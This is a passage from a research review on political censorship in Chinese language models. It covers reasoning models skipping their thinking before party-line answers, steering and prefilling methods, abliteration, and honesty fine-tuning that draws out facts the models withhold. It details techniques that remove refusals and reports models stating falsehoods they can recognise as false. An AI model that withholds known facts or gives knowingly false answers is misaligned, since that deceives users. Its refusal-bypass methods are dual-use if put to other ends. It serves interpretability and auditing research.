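Frank screened nine more models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-72B, but without the knockout test or any check on the answers. The screening covers four pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same series. For each model, the table gives the depth and necessity of the head with the highest combined score in the swap test. The last column gives the largest effect of a different intervention on any single head, measured as the fall in ℓ on the sensitive prompt:

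| Series and sizes | Depth of selected head | Necessity, as share of gap | Largest fall in ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 50% and 90% | 8.4% and 1.9% | 1.015 and 0.129 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 33% and 79% | 3.4% and 2.6% | 1.422 and 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 89% and 99% | 2.4% and 1.3% | 0.906 and 0.016 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 47% and 88% | 1.1% and 3.2% | 0.137 and 0.105 |

In every pair, the selected head lies deeper in the larger model. The Phi percentages look wrong, because models with 32 and 40 layers would give 41 and 95 per cent, but the order is the same. The effect in the last column is smaller in the larger model of every pair, by a factor of 57 in Qwen2.5 and by less than a quarter in Qwen3. Necessity falls with size in three pairs and rises in Qwen3.

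Larger models have many more heads, so each one should matter less even if the overall mechanism stays the same. The numbers in the last column also overstate a head's normal effect, because Frank subtracts five times the head's component along the chosen direction. This reverses the component and makes it four times as large, whereas an ablation would set it to zero.

The increase in depth might result from how Frank searched. Frank chose candidates in the nine additional models partly by direct logit attribution, which favours heads that write straight to the output, and these are often in late layers. The Qwen3-8B gate ranked only around 300th on this measure. In Llama-3.3-70B, the head chosen by direct attribution is in layer 77 of 80, while a head found by another screening method is in layer 26 and has a larger necessity. The layer 26 head has slightly negative sufficiency, so it does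 not qualify as a trigger either. The larger models may still have gates in their middle layers that Frank did not find.

The choice of prompts can also change which head is selected. In one Llama model, the selected head was in layer 13 with 16 prompt pairs and in layer 27 with 120. The Qwen3-8B gate was more stable and held across sets of 24, 32 and 120 pairs. Frank does not claim that the selected heads in different models correspond to each other, and advises against assuming that their locations stay the same across model generations.

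The full set of circuit tests for political censorship has been run only on Qwen3-8B. Among other Chinese companies' models, the most promising candidate is head 23 of layer 19 in Zhipu's GLM-Z1-9B, which ranked first in both the swap test and the other intervention. Within the Qwen series, the strongest head's direct contribution to refusal peaked in Qwen3-8B and fell sharply in Qwen3.5. This drop is expected in a model that has stopped refusing, but it does little to explain how Qwen3.5 produces the party line. To trace that behaviour, researchers would have to replace the refusal tokens in the attribution formula with the opening words of party-line answers, and use frank answers to the same questions as the comparison.

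## When a reasoning model skips its reasoning

In Qwen3-8B, a refusal forms over many layers, and no single component accounts for it. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, censorship often first becomes visible in the token right after the marker that opens the reasoning. The model leaves its reasoning section empty and then refuses or gives a party-line answer. Cyberey and Evans call this thought suppression.

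### One line break or two

These models have one token for a single line break and another for a double one. They reason as usual when a single break follows the opening marker, but after a double break they write the closing marker and then the answer. DeepSeek has also noticed this pattern and recommends starting the output with the opening marker and a single line break, which makes the model reason.

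Cyberey and Evans turn this choice into a score:

*t* = *p*(double break) − *p*(single break)

A model that gives the double break a probability of 0.9 and the single break 0.05 scores 0.85, the difference between the two. A score of 1 means the model is certain to skip its reasoning, and −1 means it is certain to reason. Software can read both probabilities at the end of the prompt, so calculating the score doesn't require sampled answers or a list of refusal phrases.

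They gave three distilled Qwen models 1,455 sensitive prompts, 513 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones:

| Model size | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Sensitive | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| 1.5 billion | Harmful | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 7 billion | Sensitive | 32% | 75% | 31% |
| 7 billion | Harmful | 23% | 5% | 4% |
| 32 billion | Sensitive | 44% | 75% | 42% |
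| 32 billion | Harmful | 26% | 3% | 3% |

The models skipped their reasoning on at most 3 per cent of harmless prompts. They gave no reasoning in 95 to 99 per cent of their refusals on politically sensitive prompts, compared with 10 to 19 per cent of their refusals on harmful prompts. When asked to describe a medieval torture scene in graphic detail, the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned about guidelines and possible misuse before declining. The text of political refusals therefore differs from that of safety refusals, though the same components could produce the final "I'm sorry" in both.

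The refusal rates on sensitive prompts are probably higher than they would be for ordinary political questions. One of the two prompt collections contains questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, and the other appears to be a version of the public set in which Naseh and colleagues found many harmful requests. But harmful content can't explain why the model skips its reasoning, because plainly harmful prompts rarely cause it to do so.

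The line breaks may also explain why Naseh and colleagues found so little censorship in the same distilled models. In their tests, each model gave censored answers without reasoning on at most 0.07 per cent of prompts. If their software supplied the single line break, as DeepSeek advises, the models could not have skipped their reasoning, but the paper does not say whether it did. Most of the few censored answers came after some text in the reasoning section. In one case, the model used that section to introduce itself as DeepSeek-R1, then refused a question that mentioned Tiananmen Square. Forcing the reasoning to start with the line break could produce this kind of output.

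### Skipping without refusing

The smallest model skipped its reasoning but still answered on 35 per cent of the sensitive prompts, the middle model on 44 per cent and the largest on 33 per cent. (Cyberey and Evans give the share as more than 44 per cent, but their own counts reach 44 only for the middle model.) Many of these answers repeated the party line. When asked about the geopolitical consequences of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the largest model named none and wrote that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. A question about how to propose direct elections in China produced praise for the existing electoral system.

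Whether a model refuses or answers after skipping its reasoning seems to depend on the subject. Refusals were most common on Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution, Tiananmen and criticism of Xi Jinping. Answers were most common on Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, on which the government has a position it wants repeated. Frank's steering of Qwen3-8B produced a similar split.

Cyberey and Evans don't count how many of the answers that weren't refusals gave the party line. Some were probably harmless, because Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter distilled model also skips its reasoning when it gives a short answer to an ordinary question. The full R1 model provides clearer evidence that skipped reasoning and party-line answers are linked, since nearly all the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected from it gave the party line. However, they counted an answer as censored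 only if it lacked reasoning, so their figures don't measure how often R1 reasons first and then gives the party line.

R1 must have acquired most of this behaviour in its own post-training rather than from DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to its training and writes no separate reasoning. When Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the same 10,030 prompts, it censored only 13.4 per cent of them. R1 probably learned the behaviour from examples that paired sensitive questions with set answers and no reasoning. This fits their Taiwan experiment, in which a few censored examples also led to skipped reasoning on science questions.

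The set answers can also appear where they make little sense. When a user asked how to change someone's beliefs through brainwashing, without mentioning China, the 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning and replied that China adheres to core socialist values and promotes "positive energy".

### Steering against the skip

Cyberey and Evans looked for a direction that controls whether the 7-billion-parameter model skips its reasoning. They used the same weighted estimator as for refusal, but weighted each prompt's activation by its thought-suppression score. They extracted candidate directions from 1,800 prompts and used another 1,000 to choose among them.

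To steer the model, they change the activation *h* of every token as follows:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*h* − *h₀*) · *v*] *v* + λ*k* *v*

Here *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *h₀* is the neutral reference activation. The middle term moves the activation to the neutral point along *v*. The last term moves it towards skipping if λ is positive and towards reasoning if λ is negative. The constant *k* is roughly the position of a prompt on which the model is certain to skip. If *k* is 10 and λ is −1, a Tiananmen prompt at 8 moves 18 units to −10, while a harmless prompt at −9 moves only 1 unit to reach the same point.

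The direction works as intended on the line breaks. At λ = 0 the two line breaks are about equally likely, and a negative λ makes the single break more likely. Positions along the direction also closely match the thought-suppression score on 2,200 prompts that were not used to find it. This close match is not very surprising, because the later layers use the activation at the opening marker to choose the line break.

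Cyberey and Evans give examples of the steered model's answers but don't measure how often steering improves them. In one example, the model without steering refused to answer a question about what happened in China on 4 June 1989. At λ = −1.6, it reasoned and then described protests, tanks and "tragic casualties". But it also gave 4 June, the date of the crackdown, as the start of the protests, which had begun in April.

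In the Taiwan example, the model was asked for persuasive arguments that Taiwan should break from China. Without steering, it repeated the Chinese government's position. At λ = −0.5 it reasoned, but its reasoning repeated the official history, and its answer suggested making Taiwan a "special province" of China. At λ = −1.5 it listed arguments for independence. Cyberey and Evans say the model now recognises Taiwan as an independent nation, but it had been asked to argue for independence, so the answer shows compliance more than a changed position. In its reasoning, the model also claimed that Taiwan gained recognition as an independent nation in 1971, the year it lost its United Nations seat to Beijing.

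In a fourth example, a user asked for code words based on Winnie the Pooh to get criticism of Xi Jinping past censors. At λ = −1.5, the model reasoned about the request and called it concerning, but refused. It offered some vague advice about wordplay only at λ = −2.5. Restoring the reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will answer, or that its answer will be accurate.

### Does the skip cause the refusal?

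If skipping caused refusals, a skip should predict a refusal well, and forcing one should produce refusals. Rager and colleagues tested both in the 70-billion-parameter distilled model. For the first test, they used a balanced set of 300 refusals and other answers from their crawl and calculated two measures:

- Recall, the share of refusals in which the model had skipped its reasoning, was 0.96.
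- Precision, the share of skips that ended in a refusal, was 0.60.

In a balanced set, these figures imply that the model also skipped its reasoning on about 64 per cent of the prompts it did not refuse. Skips are therefore common in refusals but predict them poorly. The counts from Cyberey and Evans are similar, with precision between 0.41 and 0.56 on sensitive prompts.

For the second test, Rager and colleagues took 100 harmless questions that the model normally answers and forced it to skip its reasoning. It refused three, including one about types of tea. An empty reasoning section is therefore not enough to cause a refusal.

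They still conclude that skipping makes refusal more likely, based on the model's logits, the raw scores from which it calculates token probabilities. If *d* is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Okay" at the start of the answer, their measure is

*S* = *d*(skipped) / *d*(reasoned)

The average *S* was 3.43, and Rager and colleagues treat any value above 1 as a sign that skipping favours refusal. This holds only if *d* is positive after normal reasoning. On a harmless question, "Sorry" could easily score lower than "Okay", which would make *d* negative. If *d* were −1 after reasoning and −3.43 after a skip, *S* would be 3.43 even though refusal had become less likely. Subtracting one value of *d* from the other, instead of dividing, would avoid this problem. Rager and colleagues do not report the signs of *d*, so the three refusals in 100 are better evidence than the ratio.

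Tests on harmless questions also can't show how skipping the reasoning affects answers to sensitive ones. Naseh and colleagues tried the opposite intervention on the full R1 model, starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking" and repeating the phrase until the model continued. R1 then gave uncensored answers to 97.9 per cent of the 10,030 prompts it had previously censored. In 202 of the 215 remaining cases, it wrote out its reasoning and still refused or gave a set answer.

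The two interventions suggest that the political subject triggers the censored answer and that the empty reasoning section helps produce it. But the added phrase might have helped for another reason, because it also makes the text look like the start of an ordinary answer. A test that supplied only the single line break would separate the two effects.

A model's reasoning can also include the party line. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested R1 on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and R1 passed none in either Chinese or English. The paper reports that R1's reasoning included the instruction that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". Other models can reason about a topic and then refuse to answer. Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, and most of those 13 were about Tiananmen. In one refusal, the model gave the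 date of the crackdown in its reasoning and said that many people were killed, then concluded that the subject was too sensitive to summarise.

### Facts in the reasoning but not in the answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of omission in R1. They took 646 topics from an archive of censored Chinese articles and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one. Twelve requests produced an error or an empty reply. For the others, they calculated a relevance score:

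relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

If the reasoning contains four words from the topic and the answer contains one, the score is 25. The score was zero on 72 topics, about 11 per cent, because the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's words. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

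None of the 20 neutral topics scored zero, but a sample this small would contain no zeros about one time in ten even if the true rate were 11 per cent. The scores as a whole are better evidence, because they were significantly lower on the sensitive topics. Reasoning and answers can also differ on non-political questions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which gave models hints about the answers to test questions, reports that the reasoning often acknowledged a hint that the final answer left out. This happened even with R1, which the paper counts among the more transparent models.

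To find out what R1's answers left out, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "fact" and "government" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. So did "review", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve". V3 received the reasoning as a new prompt, so some of these differences may have arisen because V3 reviewed the text instead of answering the original question.

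Their measure of similarity between the two answers is also flawed. It weights each word by log(2 / (1 + *n*)), where *n* is the number of answers that contain it. A word found in only one answer gets a weight of log 1, which is zero, so the omissions the formula is meant to detect don't affect the result. The software may have used a different version of the formula from the one in the paper.

R1 hardly ever skipped its reasoning in this study, although Naseh and colleagues drew on the same archive and found frequent skipping. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used distilled models with stricter moderation, but the high rates in that study came from the full R1. A likelier explanation is that Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own interface, which may force the model to reason or may alter its answers afterwards. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026)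 found that R1's answers on China differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, while answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. The omissions that Qiu and colleagues found may therefore come partly from DeepSeek's service rather than from the model's weights.

### When reasoning strengthens a refusal

On harmful requests, written reasoning seems to have the opposite effect. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 on 100 harmful instructions, all of which it normally refused. None of the tests used political questions. They steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to its reasoning:

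| Steering | Reasoning | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original text kept | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Text from the steered run | 48% |

Keeping the original reasoning, which argued for refusal, made steering much less effective. Reasoning written under steering turned nearly half of the refusals into answers, even after the steering stopped. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model's readiness to refuse depends on both its activations and its written reasoning.

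They did not test the model with its reasoning removed and no steering, so some of the 70 per cent might come from removing the reasoning alone. That would still mean that the reasoning supports refusal, but not that it resists steering. All the results come from one model.

Consistent with the earlier counts, distilled models usually reason before they refuse a harmful request, so their reasoning includes reasons to refuse. They usually write no reasoning on political prompts, and when made to reason, they often recall facts that the canned answer would have left out. Steering a reasoning model to remove political censorship may therefore work better if the model writes its reasoning again, because old reasoning in favor of refusal could undo part of the effect.

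### Newer DeepSeek models

DeepSeek's newer models still treat criticism of China differently, but no published test appears to measure whether they skip their reasoning. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with political influence campaigns, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless requests but only 18 per cent of those based on claims critical of China. This gap was the largest among 19 models, and V4 Pro's was 55 percentage points. The low compliance could come from the model, with or without reasoning, or from a filter on the hosted service. Researchers with the weights could settle the question by comparing how likely the model is to start and to close its reasoning on sensitive and harmless prompts.

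## Whether the withheld facts are still in the model

When Qwen3 writes that the Chinese government has always protected Uyghur culture, it may be repeating the only version it learned, either because its developers filtered critical accounts out of the training text or because official accounts far outnumbered them. Or it may have learned about detention camps and language restrictions during pretraining, then learned during post-training to leave them out.

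If a model never learned a fact, it can state it only by luck. A new prompt format or some training on an unrelated subject should leave its answers about as wrong as before, and it should be unable to identify them as false. If the model learned the fact but withholds it, it should sometimes state the fact when asked the same question repeatedly, and do so more often when a change of format or unrelated training disrupts its usual way of answering. It may also be able to identify its false answers as false. A single model can lack some facts and withhold others.

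GLM-Z1 still contains the facts it withholds in Chinese, since it answers the same questions in English. It is harder to tell whether models that give the party line in every language still contain the facts. Their reasoning offers only limited evidence. Qiu and colleagues found topic words in R1's reasoning that were missing from its answers, but those words came from the prompt, so R1 could have repeated them without knowing anything about the events.

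### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

The most direct test is *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics: Tiananmen, Tibet, the Dalai Lama, Xinjiang, the Uyghurs, Falun Gong, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Liu Xiaobo, Xi Jinping, Covid-19 and the Great Leap Forward. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 for false to 100 for correct, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, with limits on how many could come from each topic. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

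A question that Qwen3 always refuses averages 50, while one that it answers falsely four times and correctly once averages about 20, so choosing questions with low averages favours false answers over refusals. The researchers intended this because they expected that removing refusal would solve the always-refused questions too easily. They say Qwen3 sometimes answers the chosen questions correctly, which would be a sign that it knows the facts. But a question with five false answers would average 0 and be among the first chosen, so the set may include questions that Qwen3 cannot answer at all.

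To find out what a full answer would contain, the researchers put each question 20 times to GPT-4.1-mini, which discusses these subjects freely. GPT-5.2 split the answers into individual claims, and software merged claims with nearly the same meaning. Gemini 3 Flash then checked each claim, and the researchers dropped any that appeared in fewer than three of the 20 answers. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For the question of why the authorities detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008, for example, the facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired the manifesto. Because language models did the checking, the list could still contain errors that GPT and Gemini share.

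Each tested model then answered every question ten times. Gemini checked whether each answer was a refusal, gave the others an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and recorded whether each reference fact was stated, missing or contradicted. Casademunt and colleagues report results for single answers and for all ten together. In the pooled results, a fact counts as stated if more answers state it than contradict it. A fact stated once and omitted nine times counts as stated, while one stated twice and contradicted three times counts as contradicted. Pooling helps measure what a model knows, because a known fact may appear in only one answer out of ten, but it also gives more credit to lucky guesses.

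Most of the tests used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller reasoning model that also accepts images. Casademunt and colleagues left out the 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 because it gave false answers much less often than R1 itself. They report that GLM, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo also scored well without any intervention, although Kimi still showed some signs of censorship. The results therefore apply to the more heavily censored Chinese models.

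### What brings the facts out

The researchers tried eight main methods, none of which gives the model any information about the sensitive topics:

- **Plain text completion** drops the chat template and places the question in a document for the model to continue.
- **Prefilling the answer** supplies the first words, usually the question turned into a statement.
- **Prefilling the user's turn** has the model continue the user's message instead of its own.
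- **Examples in context** puts 16 unrelated questions before the sensitive one, each with a correct answer that the model itself gave earlier.
- **Honesty fine-tuning** trains the model on frank assessments of whether an earlier answer was honest.
- **Steering** uses a direction computed from activations under instructions to be accurate and to be inaccurate.
- **Abliteration** removes the refusal direction from the weights permanently. The researchers used ready-made versions, whose makers had also trained them lightly to repair any damage.
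- **An honesty instruction** tells the model to be truthful or neutral.

The table gives the share of reference facts that each model stated over ten answers, with the share it contradicted in brackets. Most of the remaining facts did not appear in any answer.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% (22.2%) | 26.5% (43.8%) |
| Plain text completion | 85.1% (7.5%) | 60.9% (22.1%) |
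| Prefilling the answer | 77.4% (14.7%) | 36.7% (36.2%) |
| Prefilling the user's turn | 53.6% (21.0%) | 18.4% (20.7%) |
| Examples in context | 85.9% (8.3%) | 49.7% (37.9%) |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% (16.6%) | 73.2% (20.2%) |
| Steering | 84.9% (9.9%) | 39.5% (37.0%) |
| Abliteration | 85.7% (9.0%) | 42.5% (38.0%) |
| Honesty instruction | 76.1% (19.6%) | 26.9% (42.0%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for reference | 97.8% (0.8%) | 97.8% (0.8%) |

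Asking the same question repeatedly brings out more of the facts, even with no intervention. A typical answer from Qwen3-32B stated 45 per cent of them, but ten answers together stated 69 per cent. Evidently, much of what the larger model leaves out of any one answer is still in the model.

Honesty fine-tuning raised the share of facts the smaller model stated from 26.5 to 73.2 per cent, and cut the share it contradicted by more than half. In single answers, the share stated rose from 14 to 52 per cent. The same training had much less effect on Qwen3-32B. Examples in context, abliteration, text completion and steering worked best on that model, but their results are too close to rank because each figure has a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

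Abliteration nearly eliminated refusals in both models, but in the smaller one the share of individual answers that contradicted at least one fact rose from 45 to 58 per cent. Some of the answers that replaced refusals were apparently false. This would be expected if refusing and giving the party line are partly separate behaviours, as Frank's steering experiments on Qwen3-8B also suggest. The honesty instruction raised the smaller model's refusal rate from about 18 to 35 per cent.

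In the version of plain text completion that worked best, the document presents a censored reply and then introduces a second, unbiased speaker, whose words the model has to supply. The gain could come from removing the chat template, from adding the new speaker, or from both. The completions were also much longer than ordinary answers, which gave the model more room to mention facts.

Switching reasoning on made little difference. Qwen3-32B then stated 74.2 per cent of the facts. The smaller model, which often reasoned in both conditions because its creators had not trained it to skip reasoning, stated 22.3 per cent. An empty reasoning section therefore can't be the main reason Qwen3 gives false answers, whatever its effect in R1.

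### Why honesty training could not have taught the facts

Fine-tuning usually adds information, but the training examples behind the jump from 26.5 to 73.2 per cent have nothing to do with China. In each one, a system instruction gives the model a role, sometimes with a hidden motive, and the model answers a question in that role. The user then asks whether the answer was fully honest and unbiased, and the model assesses it. In one example, the model plays a language coach who is told to care only about test scores and to keep quiet about this.

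The gain of 47 percentage points corresponds to roughly 700 facts about subjects such as Falun Gong and Charter 08. The training used at most 5,000 examples, about coaching and similar matters, which could not have supplied these facts. It also did not pass on a Western model's knowledge, because the examples were written by Qwen3-32B, which is itself censored. Unless the trained model guessed the facts, they must already have been in its weights.

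A more serious objection is that the model could be guessing, because the questions often contain part of the answer. One question, about the restrictions on Tibetan Buddhist practice that human rights groups have reported, reveals that such reports exist. A model that no longer followed the party line could list the usual kinds of restriction without having learned about any particular case. It would be much harder to guess that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996. The scores combine both kinds of fact.

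The grading also misses some invented details. When Qwen3-32B answered a question about Liu Xiaobo's relatives under steering, Gemini counted nine reference facts and no contradictions, but the answer called his wife Liu Xiaoyu instead of Liu Xia. Gemini's honesty score of 20 suggests that it detected a problem, but the fact count doesn't reflect it. Abliterated models invent details too. Researchers could measure how much the models guess by asking about crackdowns that never happened and counting the plausible details in the answers. They could also score only names, dates and numbers.

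Guessing is unlikely to explain all of these results. Qwen3-32B stated more than two-thirds of the facts without any intervention. After honesty training, the smaller model stated more facts and also contradicted fewer. A model making up accusations at random would probably contradict the reference facts more often.

### Honesty or disruption

Some of the successful methods may work by disturbing the censorship rather than by making the model honest. The researchers put correctly answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in the model's context to encourage more correct answers, but random chat exchanges also raised the honesty scores considerably. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and declined at 32, which is also odd if the model was learning to be truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that models may forget their censorship training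 in conversations with several turns.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers used as a control, also made the models more truthful, though less so than fine-tuning on the honesty examples. The benefit disappeared when the models were trained on Alpaca answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2, though the paper describes this result as a decrease in one place and as close to the baseline in another. This counts against the idea that any further training weakens the censorship. The original answers came from a Western model and may reflect some of its behavior. However, these comparisons use only the ten tuning questions, which are too few to separate small effects from noise.

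These controls change the explanation of why the methods work, but they don't weaken the case that the model still has the facts. Random chat contains no more information about Xinjiang than TruthfulQA does. If random chat leads a model to state more facts, the model must have already had them or guessed them.

### Larger models

The two simplest methods also worked on three much larger open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a May 2025 update of R1, MiniMax-M2.5 comes from the Shanghai company MiniMax, and Qwen3.5-397B is the largest of the Qwen models in the study. The shares of facts stated over ten answers were:

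| Model | No method | Plain text completion | Examples in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

The share of facts that R1 contradicted fell from about 25 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. Its baseline score was as low as that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but with 16 unrelated questions and answers in context, it scored within 6 points of GPT-4.1-mini. Ignorance can't explain the low baseline, because the examples didn't supply the missing facts.

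Frank found that two small Qwen3.5 models answered every sensitive question with the party line and refused none. The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, at least, still contains most of the facts, which makes it less likely that those answers came from Alibaba filtering its training text more strictly. Qwen3.5-397B responded less to examples in context than the other two models and still contradicted 20 per cent of the facts with that method, so its censorship may be harder to disturb.

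The examples visibly influenced R1's written reasoning. Before addressing the topic, R1 often wrote that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions. In two cases that Casademunt and colleagues reproduce, it described this as a sign of curiosity, then discussed the removal of presidential term limits and protests over Tibetan-language schooling.

When given text to complete, R1 and MiniMax often continued past the answer and made up more sensitive questions, each with an official reply and a franker one. In one of these, R1 wrote the standard formula that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China, then added that Taiwan has its own elected government, armed forces and foreign policy. The document had set up a contrast between two speakers but had not mentioned Taiwan, so R1 had evidently learned both the facts and which of them Chinese censors restrict.

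### Whether a model can tell that its answer is false

A model that has the facts might also detect that its party-line answer conflicts with them. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by having each model judge its own earlier answers. They counted an answer as truthful if it had an honesty score above 50, stated more than half of the facts and contradicted none, and as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and stated no more than half of the facts. They excluded the rest, which makes the task easier, but other definitions gave broadly similar results.

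Their measure is balanced accuracy:

*B* = (share of untruthful answers flagged + share of truthful answers passed) / 2

Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9 per cent of its untruthful answers and passed 91.7 per cent of its truthful ones, which gives 86.3 per cent. A judge that flagged everything, or nothing, would score 50. The results were:

| Judge | Answers from Qwen3-32B | Answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
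|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, told that another model wrote the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| The same model after honesty training, judging as if another model's | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| The same model after honesty training, asked to confess | 61.1% | 63.1% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

When judging whether its own answers are truthful, Qwen3-32B comes within 6 points of GPT-4.1-mini, the uncensored judge. The smaller model trails by 13 points, though this gap is less certain because the model gave few truthful answers to judge. GPT-4.1-mini also has an advantage because the reference facts came from its own answers. Models do worse when they have to confess that an answer was untruthful. The smaller model confessed after about half of its truthful answers but only a fifth of its untruthful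 ones, which is worse than chance.

The experiment doesn't establish that the models know the truth while they are writing the falsehood. The models are instructed to judge whether an answer is accurate, unbiased and free of evasion. A model could fail a party-line answer for its recognisable style, full of references to law, stability and national unity, without knowing anything about the events described. To separate style from content, researchers could have the models judge false answers written in a neutral tone and accurate ones written in official language.

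A model's ability to judge its answers correctly afterwards also doesn't show what happened inside it as it wrote them. The probe is meant to help with that, because it reads the activations directly. It was trained on 306 pairs in which the model gives the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The subjects have nothing to do with Chinese politics, so the probe cannot have learned to recognise sensitive topics. Casademunt and colleagues take its success as further evidence that censored models represent whether their statements are true.

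Their own checks make this reading doubtful. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen false statement higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, the probes scored 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller, and on answers to the ten tuning questions they scored about 0.55 for both. They scored higher, around 0.8, on a set of role-played deceptions. Since the training pairs differ only in the instruction, the probes probably learned to detect whether the model is playing a deceptive part rather than whether a sentence is true. Reciting the party line might count as playing such a part. The researchers also used these same checks to choose the best of ten instructions and the best layer, so the scores may be slightly too high.

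The probes also vary in practical value. At the chosen threshold, the probe for Qwen3-32B flagged 86 per cent of untruthful answers, but also 43 per cent of truthful ones. The probe for the smaller model flagged 69 per cent of untruthful answers and 3 per cent of truthful ones.

### Methods that found little

Prefilling the user's turn had uncovered secrets that researchers had trained models to keep, but it failed here. Both Qwen models stated fewer facts than with no method. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words. Qwen3-32B completed the user's message and then answered it with the same censorship as before. Adding random noise to the activations had sometimes helped in earlier work, but here it made so little difference that the researchers moved it to an appendix.

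The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder but covers only one model. It had about 65,000 features. If a model represents a fact internally without stating it, a feature for that fact might become active. They trained the autoencoder on general web text and chat. They kept passages about sensitive Chinese topics out of the text they used to describe the features, because a description could otherwise have revealed the answer by quoting a document.

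A few features looked promising. One for handing out leaflets became active on a question about how Falun Gong followers abroad organise protests, and they often do distribute leaflets. But most of the active features only reflected words already in the text. Failing to find the facts among the features is only weak evidence that they are missing, because the same model states most of them when it continues a plain document. A model can therefore store a fact that does not appear as a readable feature at the point where the answer begins, at least with a network of this size and training.

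No method recovered all the facts. The best results were 86 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 73 per cent for the smaller model, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall because the researchers took the facts from GPT-4.1-mini's own answers, which it tends to repeat. Another uncensored model with the same knowledge would include different details and score lower. An open-weight Western model of the same size as each Qwen model would be a fairer standard.

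Some of the facts that remain missing may not be in the model at all. An 8-billion-parameter model stores less than a large one, and obscure details are the first to be left out. To distinguish absent facts from those still censored, researchers could pool the answers from all the methods and examine the facts that never appear. If those were mostly obscure details of any kind, the likely cause would be limited capacity. If they were well known abroad but absent from the Chinese web, the likely cause would be the training text.

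### What the training text contributes

Chinese state media is a substantial part of the text from which models learn about Chinese politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, for matches with two sets of articles. One set was about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the other was about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Documents counted as a match if they shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

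About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. That is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove the material just by blocking those sites.

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same events, or on a random sample of the remaining web documents in CulturaX. They then gave each version standard post-training in English. Almost 80 per cent of the time, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of the original model. The other two sets of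 documents had weaker effects. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied in Chinese that China is an autocracy, while the original model and the version trained on the random web sample both called it one.

This Llama model's answers changed because it was trained on more text from one side, not because anyone trained it to withhold anything. A Chinese model could learn the party line in the same way and still have learned the facts from other documents. The elicitation results therefore suggest that the models have the facts, but they don't prove that post-training taught the models to withhold them. The official version might just be the most likely continuation in an ordinary chat, and a different prompt might make the other version more likely.

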